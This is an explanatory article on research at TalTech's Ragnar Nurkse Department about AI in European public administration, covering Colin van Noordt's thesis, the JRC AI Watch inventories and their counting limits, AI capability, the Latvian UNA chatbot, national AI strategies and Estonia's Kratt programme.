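# TalTech Ragnar Nurkse Department research on artificial intelligence in public administration

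## Who does this research, and what does it ask?

The Ragnar Nurkse Department of Innovation and Governance is a social-science department in the School of Business and Governance at Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) in Estonia. It is named after the economist Ragnar Nurkse (1907–1959). Its staff study government, innovation and technology, and some of them study artificial intelligence (AI) in public administration, meaning the ministries, agencies and local authorities that carry out government policy and deliver public services.

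The Nurkse researchers write articles and books and advise governments. They leave building AI systems to TalTech's engineers. According to TalTech, its School of Information Technology and Department of Software Science set up an AI centre in 2024. The Nurkse researchers' best-known work on AI is the doctoral research of Colin van Noordt, who defended his thesis in December 2023 and did much of the research while also working for the European Commission's AI monitoring service.

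### The research groups

At the end of 2024 the department had 39 academic staff and 27 doctoral students, according to TalTech's *Research and Development* (2024). They worked in seven research groups, none of which has AI as its main subject. Most of the AI work has come from two of them, Big Data in Social Sciences, led by Anu Masso, and Public Sector Innovation, led by Veiko Lember. Among the other five, Ringa Raudla's group studies budgets and financial regulation, and Tiina Randma-Liiv's group studies public management and how governments handle crises. Erkki Karo, who also directs the department, leads a group on innovation policy. Wolfgang Drechsler's group compares traditions of government, lately Buddhist and Islamic ones, and Vasileios Kostakis leads a group on technology and sustainability.

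The department's research groups form around its chosen themes and funded projects, so the list changes over the years. A doctoral student can belong to more than one group. The e-governance group under Robert Krimmer, where readers might expect to find the AI research, ran only until September 2021, according to TalTech's *2021. aasta teadus- ja arendustegevuse aruanne*, the department's research report for that year. It worked on internet voting, digital identity and open data. It also coordinated a large EU project on the "once-only principle", under which public bodies share data so that people need not supply the same information twice. The University of Tartu elected Krimmer to a chair in 2020, and his group's members joined other groups the following year.

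Van Noordt came to AI differently. In 2019 he and Masso were both in Drechsler's governance group, where Masso had just started a new line of research on data, technology and society, according to TalTech's *2019. aasta teadus- ja arendustegevuse aruanne*. By 2020 Masso had her own group, and van Noordt was one of its doctoral students.

### The people who work on AI

Van Noordt studies the value public services get from AI and what a public body needs to get it. He trained in public administration at Leiden and then took a joint master's degree in public sector innovation and e-governance from Leuven, Münster and TalTech.

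Masso studies the same systems from the perspective of the people they affect. She is a professor of big data in the social sciences, and her projects have covered predictive policing (forecasting crime from data) and automated welfare decisions around the Baltic Sea. In a 2020 article, she and Tayfun Kasapoglu compared how Syrian refugees and data experts saw an algorithm for relocating refugees. According to TalTech, her group's main finding in 2024 was that trust in automated decisions, and the risks people see in them, vary between countries with different welfare models.

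Lember studies what governments can do with technology and how technology changes their relations with citizens and companies. In 2018 he, Rainer Kattel and Piret Tõnurist published an article on the technological capacity of the Estonian state, and his group later took part in a national project on machine learning in public services. Steven Nõmmik was a master's student in Lember's group in 2019 and stayed on for a doctorate. He studies how public bodies cooperate on digital projects that none of them controls alone and, more recently, the problems Estonian agencies have with AI tools.

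### A doctorate tied to the European Commission

In December 2018, the Commission launched AI Watch, a service for monitoring AI in Europe. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, ran it with the Commission's digital policy department. AI Watch's work included finding out what governments were doing with AI.

Van Noordt worked for AI Watch as an external expert while he wrote his thesis, according to RegHorizon's 2023 biography, *Colin van Noordt*. He also co-wrote the JRC's report on AI in public services. His closest collaborator at the JRC was Gianluca Misuraca. The two published four conference papers together in 2020, with other co-authors, according to TalTech's list of van Noordt's publications. One of them, a preliminary mapping of AI in public services across the EU, was nominated for best research paper at that year's International Conference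 on Theory and Practice of Electronic Governance, according to TalTech's *2020. aasta teadus- ja arendustegevuse aruanne*.

Misuraca also became one of van Noordt's co-supervisors, along with Joep Crompvoets of the Public Governance Institute at KU Leuven in Belgium. Masso was the main supervisor. Van Noordt defended the thesis on 1 December 2023. By then Misuraca had moved to the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, according to TalTech's notice of the defence, *Public Value Creation with Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Public Administration* (2023).

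Van Noordt's 2023 thesis, *Public value creation with Artificial Intelligence technologies in public administration*, consists of six articles. Misuraca co-wrote three, and Luca Tangi, a researcher at the JRC, co-wrote two others, so only one has no co-author from the JRC, the Commission's science service. Masso co-wrote none of the six, though she and van Noordt published other work together.

This arrangement helps because AI Watch existed to gather information on AI from governments all over Europe, which a doctoral student working alone would struggle to do. But the Commission also wants public bodies to take up AI, so much of the evidence comes from an institution with a stake in the subject. This is less of a problem for a list of AI projects, which outsiders can check fairly easily, than for claims about whether those projects benefited anyone, which take more judgement. For those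 claims, it helps that van Noordt did not treat uptake as a success in itself.

### Public value, and two different questions

Public value is what a public body's work is worth to citizens and society. It includes service quality, fairness and trust as well as savings.

An invented example shows the difference. A benefits office decides 1,000 claims a month. Each takes 30 days, and the office wrongly refuses 20 people. It then brings in an AI system to sort the claims. Decisions now take 5 days, but wrongful refusals rise to 60. By the office's own measures the change is a success, because the queue has gone and the cost per claim has dropped. Most claimants are better off too, since they get the right answer 25 days sooner. But every month 40 more people lose money that the law entitles them to. Some will appeal, some will give up, and some will stop trusting the office.

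Whether public value has gone up or down depends on how much weight one gives to days of waiting and to wrongful refusals, since no unit of measurement converts one into the other. It also depends on who the 40 people are. If most of them belong to one group, such as people with irregular earnings, the system is unfair in a way that the totals don't show. Finally, it depends on what the office does next. If a caseworker reviews every refusal before it goes out, the office might keep most of the speed and remove most of the new errors without changing the software.

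The breadth of public value as a concept appeals to people who study government technology, but it is also a weakness. In *Public value creation in digital government*, Panagiotopoulos, Klievink and Cordella (2019) credit public value theory with shifting attention from efficiency inside the organisation to the value that arises outside it. They also complain that researchers lack clarity about what public value means and how digital technology contributes to it. Bram Klievink is also one of the two outside professors on the notice of van Noordt's defence. Because the concept can cover almost any benefit a government claims, researchers who study public value have to specify which effects they looked for and on whom.

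TalTech researchers study two questions about AI that are easy to confuse: whether governments use it, and whether that use does any good. To answer the first, they have to find and count the systems, decide which are really AI, and note whether each is a plan, a trial or a working service. To answer the second, they have to compare a service with what it was before, or with a similar service that has no AI, and then decide which changes matter. A country could have the longest list of AI projects in Europe and get no benefit from them. The invented benefits office would be one entry on such a list whether its wrongful refusals rose or fell.

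### The six articles

Four of the articles in the thesis deal mainly with use:

- In *Conceptual challenges of researching Artificial Intelligence in public administrations* (2022), the one article he wrote alone, van Noordt asks what researchers should count as AI in the first place.
- In *Artificial intelligence for the public sector* (2022), he and Misuraca ask where governments in the EU use AI, and for which tasks.
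- In *Exploratory insights on artificial intelligence for government in Europe* (2022), the same two authors ask how public bodies come to adopt AI, adoption being the whole process from first trial to routine use.
- Van Noordt, Medaglia and Tangi (2023), in *Policy initiatives for Artificial Intelligence-enabled government*, turn to national AI strategies and ask what governments propose to do to help public bodies develop or use the technology.

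The remaining two papers are about value. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence technologies in public services* (2020), van Noordt and Misuraca ask how to assess what an AI system has done to a public service. This is the oldest of the six papers, so van Noordt was already asking about effects while the counting was still at an early stage. In *The dynamics of AI capability and its influence on public value creation* (2023), van Noordt and Tangi ask what an organisation must have in place before AI produces public value. They call this AI capability, the ability to assemble the data, skills, technology and working practices that AI requires. In the invented benefits office, having a caseworker review refusals would be one of those working practices.

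### Work since 2024

Van Noordt left for the Netherlands Court of Audit to research the government's use of algorithms and cloud services. He has become a guest lecturer at KU Leuven, according to DataFest's *Colin van Noordt*. His largest publication since the thesis is the *Research Handbook on Public Management and Artificial Intelligence* (Edward Elgar, 2024), which he co-edited. *Introduction to the research handbook on public management and artificial intelligence* (Charalabidis, Medaglia and van Noordt, 2024) opens the volume. Rony Medaglia, of Copenhagen Business School, had already worked with van Noordt on the national strategies.

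One chapter of the handbook develops the thesis's theme further. In *Analysis of driving public values of AI initiatives in government in Europe*, van Noordt, Misuraca and Mergel (2024) examine which public values drive governments to start AI projects. This question about motives falls between questions about how governments use AI and questions about its effects. An evaluator who knows the motive knows what to check first, but still has to find out whether the project worked, since an agency may start a project to improve fairness and end up with a system that is only faster.

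Within the department, Masso has continued to study how citizens see automated government. She published an article with her regular co-author Anne Kaun and van Noordt comparing basic values in AI in Estonia, Germany and Sweden. It appeared online in 2023 and in *AI & Society* in 2024. Another 2024 article, written with Kasapoglu, Kaun and Vasilis Galis, is about what people in Estonia and Sweden think of police work that runs on digital platforms. She and Kaun published a book, *The data welfare state*, in 2025.

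Nõmmik's doctoral thesis, *Governance of Cross-Organisational Digital Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025), supervised by Randma-Liiv and Lember, deals with digital projects in general. His work on AI specifically is a book chapter, *Challenges with the design and use of AI-based tools in public sector* (2025), about Estonian agencies whose ideas worked less well in practice than expected.

Most of the department's recent output is not about AI. Its 2025 titles in TalTech's catalogue range from sustainable finance and asylum policy to Sienese frescoes and football. Several are closely related to the AI research, though. Randma-Liiv, Lember and colleagues compared digital tools for citizen engagement in the three Baltic states. Raudla and colleagues studied how funding rules help or hinder public bodies that want to experiment, an issue that agencies piloting AI will also face. Two of the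 department's larger European projects had funding into 2026. One was on how governments cope with crises, and the other was the smart-city centre that TalTech set up with European money, whose grant was due to end in November 2026.

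## How much AI do European governments use, and how was it counted?

Nobody has a full count of the AI that European governments use. The best figures come from inventories, which are lists of the use cases researchers could find. A use case is one recorded instance of a public body planning, testing or using an AI system for a particular task. AI Watch researchers had collected 230 use cases by early 2020 and 686 by the end of 2021. They classed 38% of the 686 as in daily use.

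### How the researchers found and sorted the cases

Misuraca and van Noordt (2020) collected the cases for *Artificial Intelligence in public services* between May 2019 and February 2020. They began with national policy and strategy documents, then searched consultancy reports, datasets and public websites. Member state representatives helped validate the results and sent in cases the team had missed. The team also surveyed governments in January 2020. Eighteen countries answered, and nine of them had finished or started their own studies of where their administrations used AI.

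AI Watch ran four peer-learning workshops in 2020 and 2021, where officials could comment on the findings and describe their own projects. Almost 60 people came to the first, in Brussels in February 2020, including government representatives from about 20 member states. Participants picked policy areas for further study, including health, education and transport (van Noordt, Misuraca and colleagues, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence for the public sector*), and agreed to spend the second workshop on data governance. By the time it met, in September 2020, the pandemic had changed the agenda. The programme, printed in the JRC's workshop report (2021), includes a session on AI during and after COVID-19 and another on the results of the inventory.

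Misuraca and van Noordt left out AI that private companies provided without any government involvement, even in health and transport. They also left out some projects at too early a stage, because they wanted most of the list to be AI already in use.

For the second inventory, *European Landscape on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by the Public Sector*, Tangi, van Noordt and colleagues (2022) built on the first, collecting cases until December 2021 and drawing on more sources. Their main source was now online news articles. They added cases from academic papers, national collections such as that of the Dutch AI Coalition, a survey on barriers to adoption, and a worldwide collection at the Politecnico di Milano. A second researcher checked the facts and labels for each case, and the whole team decided the difficult ones. They also rechecked the oldest cases for changes some months later.

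For each case, the researchers noted the country, the level of government and what the system did, and then classified it in several ways. The type of AI describes the technology. The function is the policy area, such as health or defence, from a standard United Nations list of ten. The task is what the public body uses the system for, and the researchers took its five categories from a study of US federal agencies. For instance, the Zurich city police have used software since 2012 to forecast burglaries, so that officers can check the areas at risk. An entry for this software would list the level as local government, the type as predictive analytics, the function as public order and safety, and the task as enforcement.

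In 2022 Tangi and colleagues added more details, including who receives the service and what kind of data the system needs. They also reported whether each case was planned, in development, in a pilot, in use or abandoned.

### The results, from 2020 to 2022

The smallest count is the preliminary mapping in *The use of AI in public services* by Misuraca, van Noordt and Boukli (2020), who presented it at an online conference in September 2020, after the JRC had published the larger inventory. Hoekstra, van Veenstra and Chideock (2021), in *A Typology for Applications of Public Sector AI*, put the mapping's total at 85 examples in fifteen member states. The types of AI in the mapping included image recognition, language processing, pattern recognition and robotics.

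The JRC report of July 2020 covered 230 cases from 30 countries: the 27 EU members plus Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Chatbots and similar assistants were the most common type, with 52 cases. Predictive analytics (software that finds patterns in past data to forecast or simulate) had 37. Computer vision had 29, as did a mixed category of rule-based systems and automated decisions. About a third of all cases were in general public services. Misuraca and van Noordt wrote that several cases were still pilots or proofs of concept and that full implementation was rarer, but they did not give numbers for each stage.

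The researchers estimated how much each of the 230 systems had changed the organisation that used it. They rated 127 as technical or incremental changes, such as a chatbot with limited functions, and only three as radical. In 157 cases the main aim was better performance, usually faster or cheaper work, while 49 aimed at inclusion and 24 at openness. The researchers inferred all this from written descriptions, so the figures reflect what public bodies hoped for more than what they achieved.

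Two years later, van Noordt and Misuraca (2022) presented the landscape study to academic readers in *Artificial intelligence for the public sector*, published in *Government Information Quarterly*. The JRC released a larger update the same year, in which Tangi and colleagues covered 686 cases, again from 30 countries. They labelled 58% of the cases as machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. They labelled 30% as automated reasoning, 26% as planning and scheduling, 24% as language processing and 20% as computer vision. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one case could have several labels.

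They found that 38% of the systems, or about 260, were in daily use (their summary rounds the share to a third). A further 30% were pilots or experiments, 25% were in development and 3% were only planned. The remaining 4% had stopped, including SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, which a court in The Hague halted for violating privacy and transparency rights.

The two JRC reports can't be compared to find trends in the types of AI, because the labelling changed between them. In 2020 each case got one label, and machine learning was the label for cases that fitted no other, so it had only 17 cases, or 7%. Its rise to 58% in 2022 comes almost entirely from the change in labelling. Chatbots, the most common type in 2020, no longer had a category of their own in 2022.

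The five tasks are a better basis for comparison, since both teams used the same list:

| Task | Share of 230 cases (Misuraca and van Noordt) | Share of 686 cases (Tangi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Providing services and communicating with the public | 38% | 36% |
| Enforcing rules, for example choosing whom to inspect | 20% | 26% |
| Managing the organisation itself | 20% | 16% |
| Research and monitoring for policy | 17% | 22% |
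| Deciding on benefits or rights | 5% | 2% |

The order hardly changed even though the list almost tripled. This is mildly reassuring but weak confirmation, because the 2022 inventory started from the 2020 cases, which could make up as much as a third of it.

The bottom row may also be misleading. Tangi and colleagues conclude that governments seldom use AI to decide who gets a benefit, but they give assessing eligibility for a social benefit as an example of an "internal primary process". They count these processes, which account for 8% of cases, under managing the organisation. Some systems that affect people's benefits may therefore be in a row where readers wouldn't look for them.

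### What counts as AI?

All these totals depend on what the researchers counted as AI. Van Noordt (2022), in *Conceptual challenges of researching Artificial Intelligence in public administrations*, argues that the term means different things to different officials and researchers. This caused many practical problems in the inventories he worked on. Some administrations call their systems "algorithms" or "data science", so a search for "AI" misses them. Journalists and marketing departments also use "AI" as a buzzword, which can bring ordinary software onto the list. Even close study of a system may not settle whether it uses AI. Hoekstra and colleagues cite a Dutch study that found 74 uses of data analytics in government but could not determine how many involved AI.

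Misuraca and van Noordt counted software that assigns children to nurseries in Warsaw as AI, in the category of rule-based systems and automated decisions. Parents enter their details when they register, and the software calculates a score that it uses to place each child. As described, this doesn't involve learning from data, and a clerk using the same formula would get the same answer.

If AI is defined as systems that learn from data, the Warsaw system no longer counts. Poland's total falls from ten to nine, and the number of systems in Europe that decide on benefits or rights falls from 12 to 11. This definition could remove up to 29 cases from the Warsaw system's category alone, or 13% of the whole inventory. It might also exclude some of the chatbots, if they only match questions to prepared answers.

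Spam filters do learn from data, and email programs that include them are common throughout the public sector. Misuraca and van Noordt left them out of the inventory because counting every one would have distorted the results, yet they included a system that apparently doesn't learn. Their working definition of AI, software that shows intelligent behaviour and does tasks normally thought to need human intelligence, could cover both.

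The choice is reasonable, because the nursery formula matters far more to a family than the spam filter does, and someone studying public services would want to know about it. But the count then partly reflects what the researchers found worth recording. Tangi and colleagues declined to enter the debate over definitions. For techniques, they used the list in the European Commission's draft AI Act, which included statistical and reasoning methods as well as machine learning. The Warsaw system could qualify under that list, as could much ordinary statistical software.

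### What the inventories can support

Both papers state that their cases are not a representative sample. The researchers had no list of all the AI systems in European government to sample at random, so they used the cases they could find. Those depended on what governments disclosed, what journalists wrote about and what was available in a language the researchers could read. There are hardly any defence cases, for example, and Tangi and colleagues suggest secrecy as one reason.

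The inventories can't be used to calculate an adoption rate because they include only public bodies that use AI. To say that 20% of public bodies use AI, a researcher has to ask a known set of them and also count those that don't. The cases also vary in size. A self-driving snowplough project at a Norwegian airport counts as one case, and so does a chatbot that answers questions from people all over Latvia about registering a company.

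These counts can't be used to rank countries either. The 2020 inventory lists eight cases for Malta and five for Germany, but this doesn't mean that Malta's government uses more AI than Germany's. The Netherlands came first in both JRC reports, and Tangi and colleagues attribute its lead in 2022 mainly to a national repository from which they could take cases. If two countries each had 100 AI systems in government, researchers might find 80 in a country that published a register and only ten, through news reports, in a country that published nothing. The first country would appear to use eight times as much AI only because it was more open.

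Tangi and colleagues counted 26 cases that started in 2016, 106 in 2018 and 167 in 2021, and they take this as confirmation that adoption is rising. Adoption probably did rise, but when they had no start date they used the date of the news article or made an estimate, so the trend partly reflects press coverage of AI. They acknowledge that rising attention contributed to the larger total. They also suggest that barriers are holding adoption back, because growth looks steady instead of exponential. The data seem too weak to support that, especially since they note that recent projects are harder to find than older ones.

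The 38% figure for daily use has similar problems. It is a share of the cases on the list, and a public body is more likely to announce a pilot than the end of one. Many entries describe a project at one point in time, based on a single article. The team often had no way to find out whether a pilot from 2019 had become a permanent service or ended within weeks. They reasonably call the figures on project stage indicative.

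They accept that individual cases may have the wrong label, but they are wrong to assume that having so many cases prevents systematic error. A large number helps when mistakes are random, because a chatbot wrongly counted as machine learning can offset a machine-learning system that was missed. But if suppliers habitually describe ordinary software as AI, 686 cases will contain the same exaggeration as 230.

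The inventories are much better evidence that AI projects exist. By 2020 the researchers had found at least one in every EU member state, in all ten functions of government and at local as well as national level. They showed that small municipalities were trying the technology, which a study of a few famous projects would have missed. They also published the whole 2022 database as open data, so anyone can look up an entry they doubt and other researchers can find cases to study in depth.

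### Where the count stands now

The inventory, now called Public Sector Tech Watch, has kept growing. In *Artificial Intelligence in European Public Administration*, Arias Sierra analysed 1,805 AI-related cases from its dataset, more than two and a half times the total in the 2022 report, and found that adoption is concentrated in western and northern Europe. That may well be true, but the same pattern would appear if governments there published more about their AI use, so the finding needs support from a survey that uses the same questions in every country.

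The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI across functions* covers a smaller collection of 200 use cases in 11 functions of government. This is not a European count, because the OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, many of them outside Europe. The OECD found AI mainly in services to the public and in internal operations, with fewer examples in policymaking. It describes adoption as fragmented and uneven. Governments had long used rule-based systems, but they used machine learning selectively and made only limited use of generative AI, which produces text or images.

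Generative AI is also the hardest kind to count in this way. When a ministry builds a chatbot, researchers can usually find a named project with a budget and perhaps a press release. An official who asks a general-purpose AI tool to shorten a memo leaves no such record, so even widespread daily use could be missing from the inventory. The JRC has since studied generative AI in European public administrations through interviews and case studies, covering both individual civil servants' use and adoption by organisations. Officials are trying it for drafting documents and handling information.

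## What helps or prevents a public body from gaining value from AI?

Many public bodies can build an AI system but struggle to keep one in use. Van Noordt and his co-authors found that good data helps, but that a public body also needs staff who can maintain the system, a legal basis for running it and the ability to change how people work. There is much less evidence on whether these systems leave the public better off, because hardly anyone measured services before and after introducing them.

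### Why good data isn't enough

In *Exploratory insights on artificial intelligence for government in Europe*, van Noordt and Misuraca (2022) studied three cases of AI adoption in public organisations and concluded that good data alone does not lead to adoption. Systems that learn from examples need data, but conditions inside and around the organisation also matter, and these conditions affect one another. For example, an agency might have excellent records but no manager willing to back a project and no right to combine its records with another agency's.

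Three cases of successful adoption can show which conditions were present but not which were decisive, because other organisations may have had the same conditions and failed.

In their study of national AI strategies, van Noordt and colleagues summarise the obstacles that other researchers have reported. Agencies often can't share data, and services that run on paper produce little data to begin with. Procurement rules leave little room for experiment. Civil servants hesitate when nobody knows who is liable for a decision made with AI, and many know too little about AI to notice where they could use it.

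Van Noordt and Tangi group such conditions under the idea of AI capability, which they divide into tangible, human and intangible components. Roughly, the tangible components are resources such as data and computing equipment, the human ones are skills, and the intangible ones include cooperation between departments and readiness to change. They found that more administrations could develop AI than could implement it. The most serious obstacles to long-term use included a lack of in-house experts to maintain and update AI systems, legal problems with deploying them, and difficulty changing the organisation so that the intended users worked with them.

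A pilot avoids most of these problems. A small team can train a model on a copy of last year's records, perhaps with a consultant's help, and show that it predicts well without any official acting on the results. In daily use, the agency needs legal authority to act on the predictions, and somebody has to notice when they get worse as the records change. The JRC report *Beyond pilots* (Molinari, van Noordt and colleagues, 2021) is about how to make AI in public services last.

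Even a system in long-term use may do harm. In *AI-augmented government transformation*, Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and Janssen (2025) cite the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused many people of fraud. They argue that people who examine such cases often focus on improving the algorithm and pay too little attention to how the organisation used it.

### One case, from data to service

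UNA, the Latvian chatbot that counted as a single entry in the inventories, shows how far a working system can change a service. The Register of Enterprises introduced it in 2018. Van Noordt and Misuraca (2019) studied it in *New Wine in Old Bottles*, along with chatbots in Vienna and Bonn.

The Register's staff were spending much of their time answering the same few questions by phone and email. The Register and Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, built a chatbot called UNA to answer them. This kind of chatbot matches what the user types to patterns it can recognise and replies with the relevant stored answer. People could reach UNA at any hour through the Register's website or Facebook Messenger, ask how to register or close a company, and check the progress of an application. According to the first performance figures, 44% of the questions were general ones that UNA could easily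 handle. Staff dealt with the rest and had more time for complicated cases.

The procedure for registering a company stayed the same. The founder still had to collect the documents, fill them in, sign and stamp them, send them to the Register and pay the fee. UNA also couldn't help with a new company's permits, bank account or taxes, because other organisations handle those.

The other two chatbots had similar limits. Vienna's WienBot could answer questions on about 350 topics, but it gave someone who had lost an umbrella a link to the lost property office's web pages. Bonn's GovBot, which was still in testing, helped people fill in forms and book an appointment, but they still had to attend the appointment.

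Van Noordt and Misuraca distinguish first-order changes, in which an organisation automates existing work and makes small adjustments around it, from second-order changes, in which it delivers services or makes policy in a substantially new way. They found only first-order changes in all three cases. They note that most countries already had electronic identification, so the technology for completing a transaction online largely existed. Replacing the administrative procedure was harder. Chatbots have improved greatly since 2019, but a more fluent UNA would still have sent the founder to the same forms.

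They also warn that if every agency builds its own chatbot, a citizen who once had to search ten government websites will have to question ten chatbots. They worked entirely from documents they found online and interviewed nobody, so they may have missed internal changes that the agencies never publicised.

Their scale measures how much the organisation changed, not how much the public gained. Someone who gets a correct answer at eleven at night benefits even if the Register's procedures have not changed, and a radical reorganisation can make a service worse.

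### What would an evaluation have to measure?

Van Noordt and Misuraca's *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence technologies in public services: towards an assessment framework* (2020) is a step towards a method for measuring the effects of AI. It belonged to a wider project which, according to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the public sector*, aimed to develop a way of assessing the social and economic impacts of AI in public services and to identify what helps or hinders its use.

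To assess UNA, an evaluator would have needed figures from before the launch: how many calls and emails the Register received, how many hours staff spent on them, how long it took to register a company, and how many applications were returned because of mistakes. After the launch, the evaluator would collect the same figures, along with the hours staff spent correcting the chatbot and the share of its answers that were wrong. Because UNA worked only in Latvian, the evaluator could also check whether people who don't read Latvian got a worse service than before.

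Comparing the Register with a similar office that had no chatbot would also help, since registrations might speed up for another reason, such as a simpler form. The Register would have to start measuring early, because last year's workload is hard to reconstruct if nobody recorded it.

The 44% figure can't replace these measurements. Suppose the Register used to receive 1,000 calls and emails a week, and people now ask UNA 1,000 questions a week, of which it answers 440. (Apart from the 44%, these numbers are invented.) If all 440 questions would otherwise have gone to the staff, their workload falls to 560 calls and emails. If only 110 would have, it falls to 890. The other 330 answers may well have helped people who would otherwise have searched the website or given up, but they saved the staff no time.

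Such measurements were rare. Van Noordt and Misuraca report no before-and-after comparison of the service for the three chatbots. A survey for AI Watch asked officials about the impacts they perceived, which shows what officials believe but can't establish what happened to citizens. In *Road to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence by the Public Sector*, Manzoni, Medaglia and colleagues (2022) list insufficient knowledge of impacts among the barriers to adoption. The lack of evaluation may therefore also slow adoption, since a cautious manager has little evidence to justify a new system.

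### What did governments plan to do about the obstacles?

EU governments agreed in 2018 to publish strategies or programmes for AI. Van Noordt and colleagues analysed 26 strategy documents from 25 European countries, including both Germany's original strategy and its update. They looked for policy initiatives, meaning proposed actions to help public bodies develop or use AI. They left out measures for companies, universities or society in general unless the text explicitly mentioned public administration.

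After removing 94 passages that were duplicates or too vague, they had 816. The French strategy had the most, with 77, and the Lithuanian one the fewest, with 14. The researchers then sorted the passages into 15 categories that they developed from the texts. Some passages fitted more than one category, which is why there are 1,050 codings in total:

| What the passage proposes | Codings | Share |
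|---|---|---|
| Better access to data and data management | 177 | 16.9% |
| Ethical principles and guidance | 126 | 12.0% |
| Partnerships with the private sector | 121 | 11.5% |
| Skills inside public administration | 98 | 9.3% |
| General knowledge and awareness of AI | 87 | 8.3% |
| New or revised legislation | 87 | 8.3% |
| New teams or institutions | 80 | 7.6% |
| Research on AI in government | 67 | 6.4% |
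| Testing and pilots | 66 | 6.3% |
| Funding | 49 | 4.7% |
| Technical infrastructure | 27 | 2.6% |
| Changes to working practices and culture | 22 | 2.1% |
| Sharing reusable AI solutions | 21 | 2.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | 1.4% |
| Political support | 7 | 0.7% |

Van Noordt and colleagues conclude that governments concentrate on data and the private sector and do little about internal capacity and funding. The table supports this conclusion for funding. The support is less clear for internal capacity, because skills rank fourth of the 15 categories, and skills and awareness together have 185 codings, more than data. Whether 9.3% is too little depends on how much a government needs, which the counts don't measure.

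Spain's AI strategy had 11 initiatives on skills, while those of Bulgaria, Sweden and the United Kingdom had one each and the Czech strategy had none. In Hungary's strategy, 38.7% of the initiatives were about data. A country with that emphasis could end up with well-organised data and too few people who know how to use it. The data may not even be meant for government use, since van Noordt and colleagues observe that strategies seem to open up public data mainly so that companies can build products with it.

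Relying on companies has a similar weakness. About a quarter of the initiatives in the British and Italian strategies were about working with the private sector. A public body can buy a system without being able to build one, but it still needs staff who can judge the supplier's offer and understand the terms on which the supplier may use the body's data.

The strategies rarely mention working practices and culture, which have 22 codings, an eighth as many as data. Yet Van Noordt and Tangi found that difficulty in changing the organisation was among the main reasons AI systems didn't last.

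#### Four kinds of policy instrument

To interpret these plans, van Noordt and colleagues use a classification by the political scientists Christopher Hood and Helen Margetts, who divide the tools of government into four kinds:

- Information: a government can tell people things, as in Malta's plan for a campaign to teach public officers about AI.
- Legal authority: it can require or forbid something, for example by obliging agencies to explain the AI they use.
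- Money: it can pay for something or tax it. The United Kingdom planned a £20 million fund for companies with new technology for public services.
- Organisation: it can use its own staff and institutions or create new ones, such as the AI advisory board that Lithuania proposed.

Governments usually direct these tools at citizens and companies, but in the strategies the targets are their own agencies. The 15 categories don't fit neatly into the four kinds. For example, a set of ethical principles is information if agencies are free to ignore it, but closer to legal authority if they have to follow it. Van Noordt and colleagues warn that information and other soft measures may achieve little without money or legal pressure. An awareness campaign can persuade a manager that AI would help her agency, but she still needs a budget to adopt it.

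#### Mentions are not money

A count of mentions doesn't measure spending or results. The British fund of £20 million counts as a passage about funding, and so does a passage in the Latvian strategy that describes how Estonia pays for pilot projects and says a similar programme would be valuable for Latvia. The French document suggests that the state's digital department "could" host a centre of about 30 AI officers, and this counts as an initiative whether or not anyone hired them.

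The researchers describe many passages as a mixture of intentions, wishes and active policy, and they acknowledge that governments may set out their funding in other documents. The low figure for funding is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A finance ministry could be funding AI generously through ordinary digital budgets that the AI strategy never mentions. To find out, someone would have to trace the spending from the budget to the agencies, then check which systems were still running a few years later.

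### The work that continues after launch

The AI Watch handbook by Manzoni and colleagues makes 16 recommendations to the EU and its member states. These include training programmes for public-sector innovators, better use of funding, guidelines for buying AI and frameworks for assessing its impact, all of which correspond to gaps that the strategy study identified. The three people who wrote that study also co-wrote the handbook, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

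The handbook describes three general approaches among European governments: some lead in using AI themselves, some depend on the private sector and some focus on data. However, van Noordt and colleagues found no clear distinction between countries in the strategy study, published a year later. The three approaches are probably emphases that one government can combine.

None of the 16 recommendations is mainly about maintenance, although van Noordt and Tangi found that a lack of people to maintain systems was a serious obstacle. Tangi and colleagues give a better idea of how much work maintenance involves. They interviewed 14 people, mostly IT managers, who had worked on AI projects for public administrations in ten European countries. They found many of the projects through the AI Watch inventory and chose ones that had at least reached the pilot stage.

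The interviews support the earlier conclusion about data. One IT director said that their organisation was doing well on data strategy and privacy but had bottlenecks with people and processes. The interviewees also described new work. Officials had to label examples by hand to train a system, and in one organisation staff from various departments did this during the pandemic. Subject specialists had to check and correct the system's output. One organisation in Finland compares each year's results with the previous year's and reviews the legal and ethical risks.

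A manager in Portugal said that staff had to train a chatbot every day for 18 to 24 months before it was good enough. The manager's team of 30 ran 14 AI applications and spent 65% of its time maintaining and improving them. This is equivalent to about 20 full-time staff, or 1.4 per application.

Based on these figures, a public body has to keep paying for AI capability after the launch, and each new system adds to the cost. A grant that covers only the pilot will run out just as the permanent costs begin, which would help explain why so many administrations can develop AI but not keep it in use.

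The Portuguese figures come from one team, though, and Tangi and colleagues avoided simple ready-made tools, which probably need less attention. They also chose projects that had reached the pilot stage, so they can't say whether failed projects lacked the same teams and routines. They did not examine what the changes achieved for the public, so the study doesn't show whether the 14 Portuguese applications benefited citizens enough to justify the work the manager described.

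## How does the research relate to Estonia's Kratt programme?

The Kratt programme is the Estonian government's effort to spread the use of AI, above all in public services. The Nurkse Department doesn't run it, but three of the department's researchers worked on MAITT, a project that built and assessed four AI prototypes in support of the programme's lead ministry. The project team could often make good predictions but had much more trouble finding agencies ready to use them. There is no good evidence that the research has changed government policy.

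### The programme

A kratt is a servant creature in Estonian folklore, and the government uses the word for a practical AI application that does one particular job. The name is partly a warning. Siim Sikkut, the official who chaired the programme's expert group, wrote that AI could do harm if left unattended, like the kratts in the stories.

The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications and the Government Office set up Estonia's AI Taskforce in 2018, with members from government, universities and companies. In May 2019 the taskforce reported that the public sector was using or testing 16 AI systems, up from only a few a year earlier (Estonia's AI Taskforce, 2019). It argued that a country with a shrinking, ageing population had to automate as much routine work as it could. It advised starting pilots in as many fields as possible and writing a long-term strategy once there was some experience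 to base it on. It saw no need for a special "kratt act".

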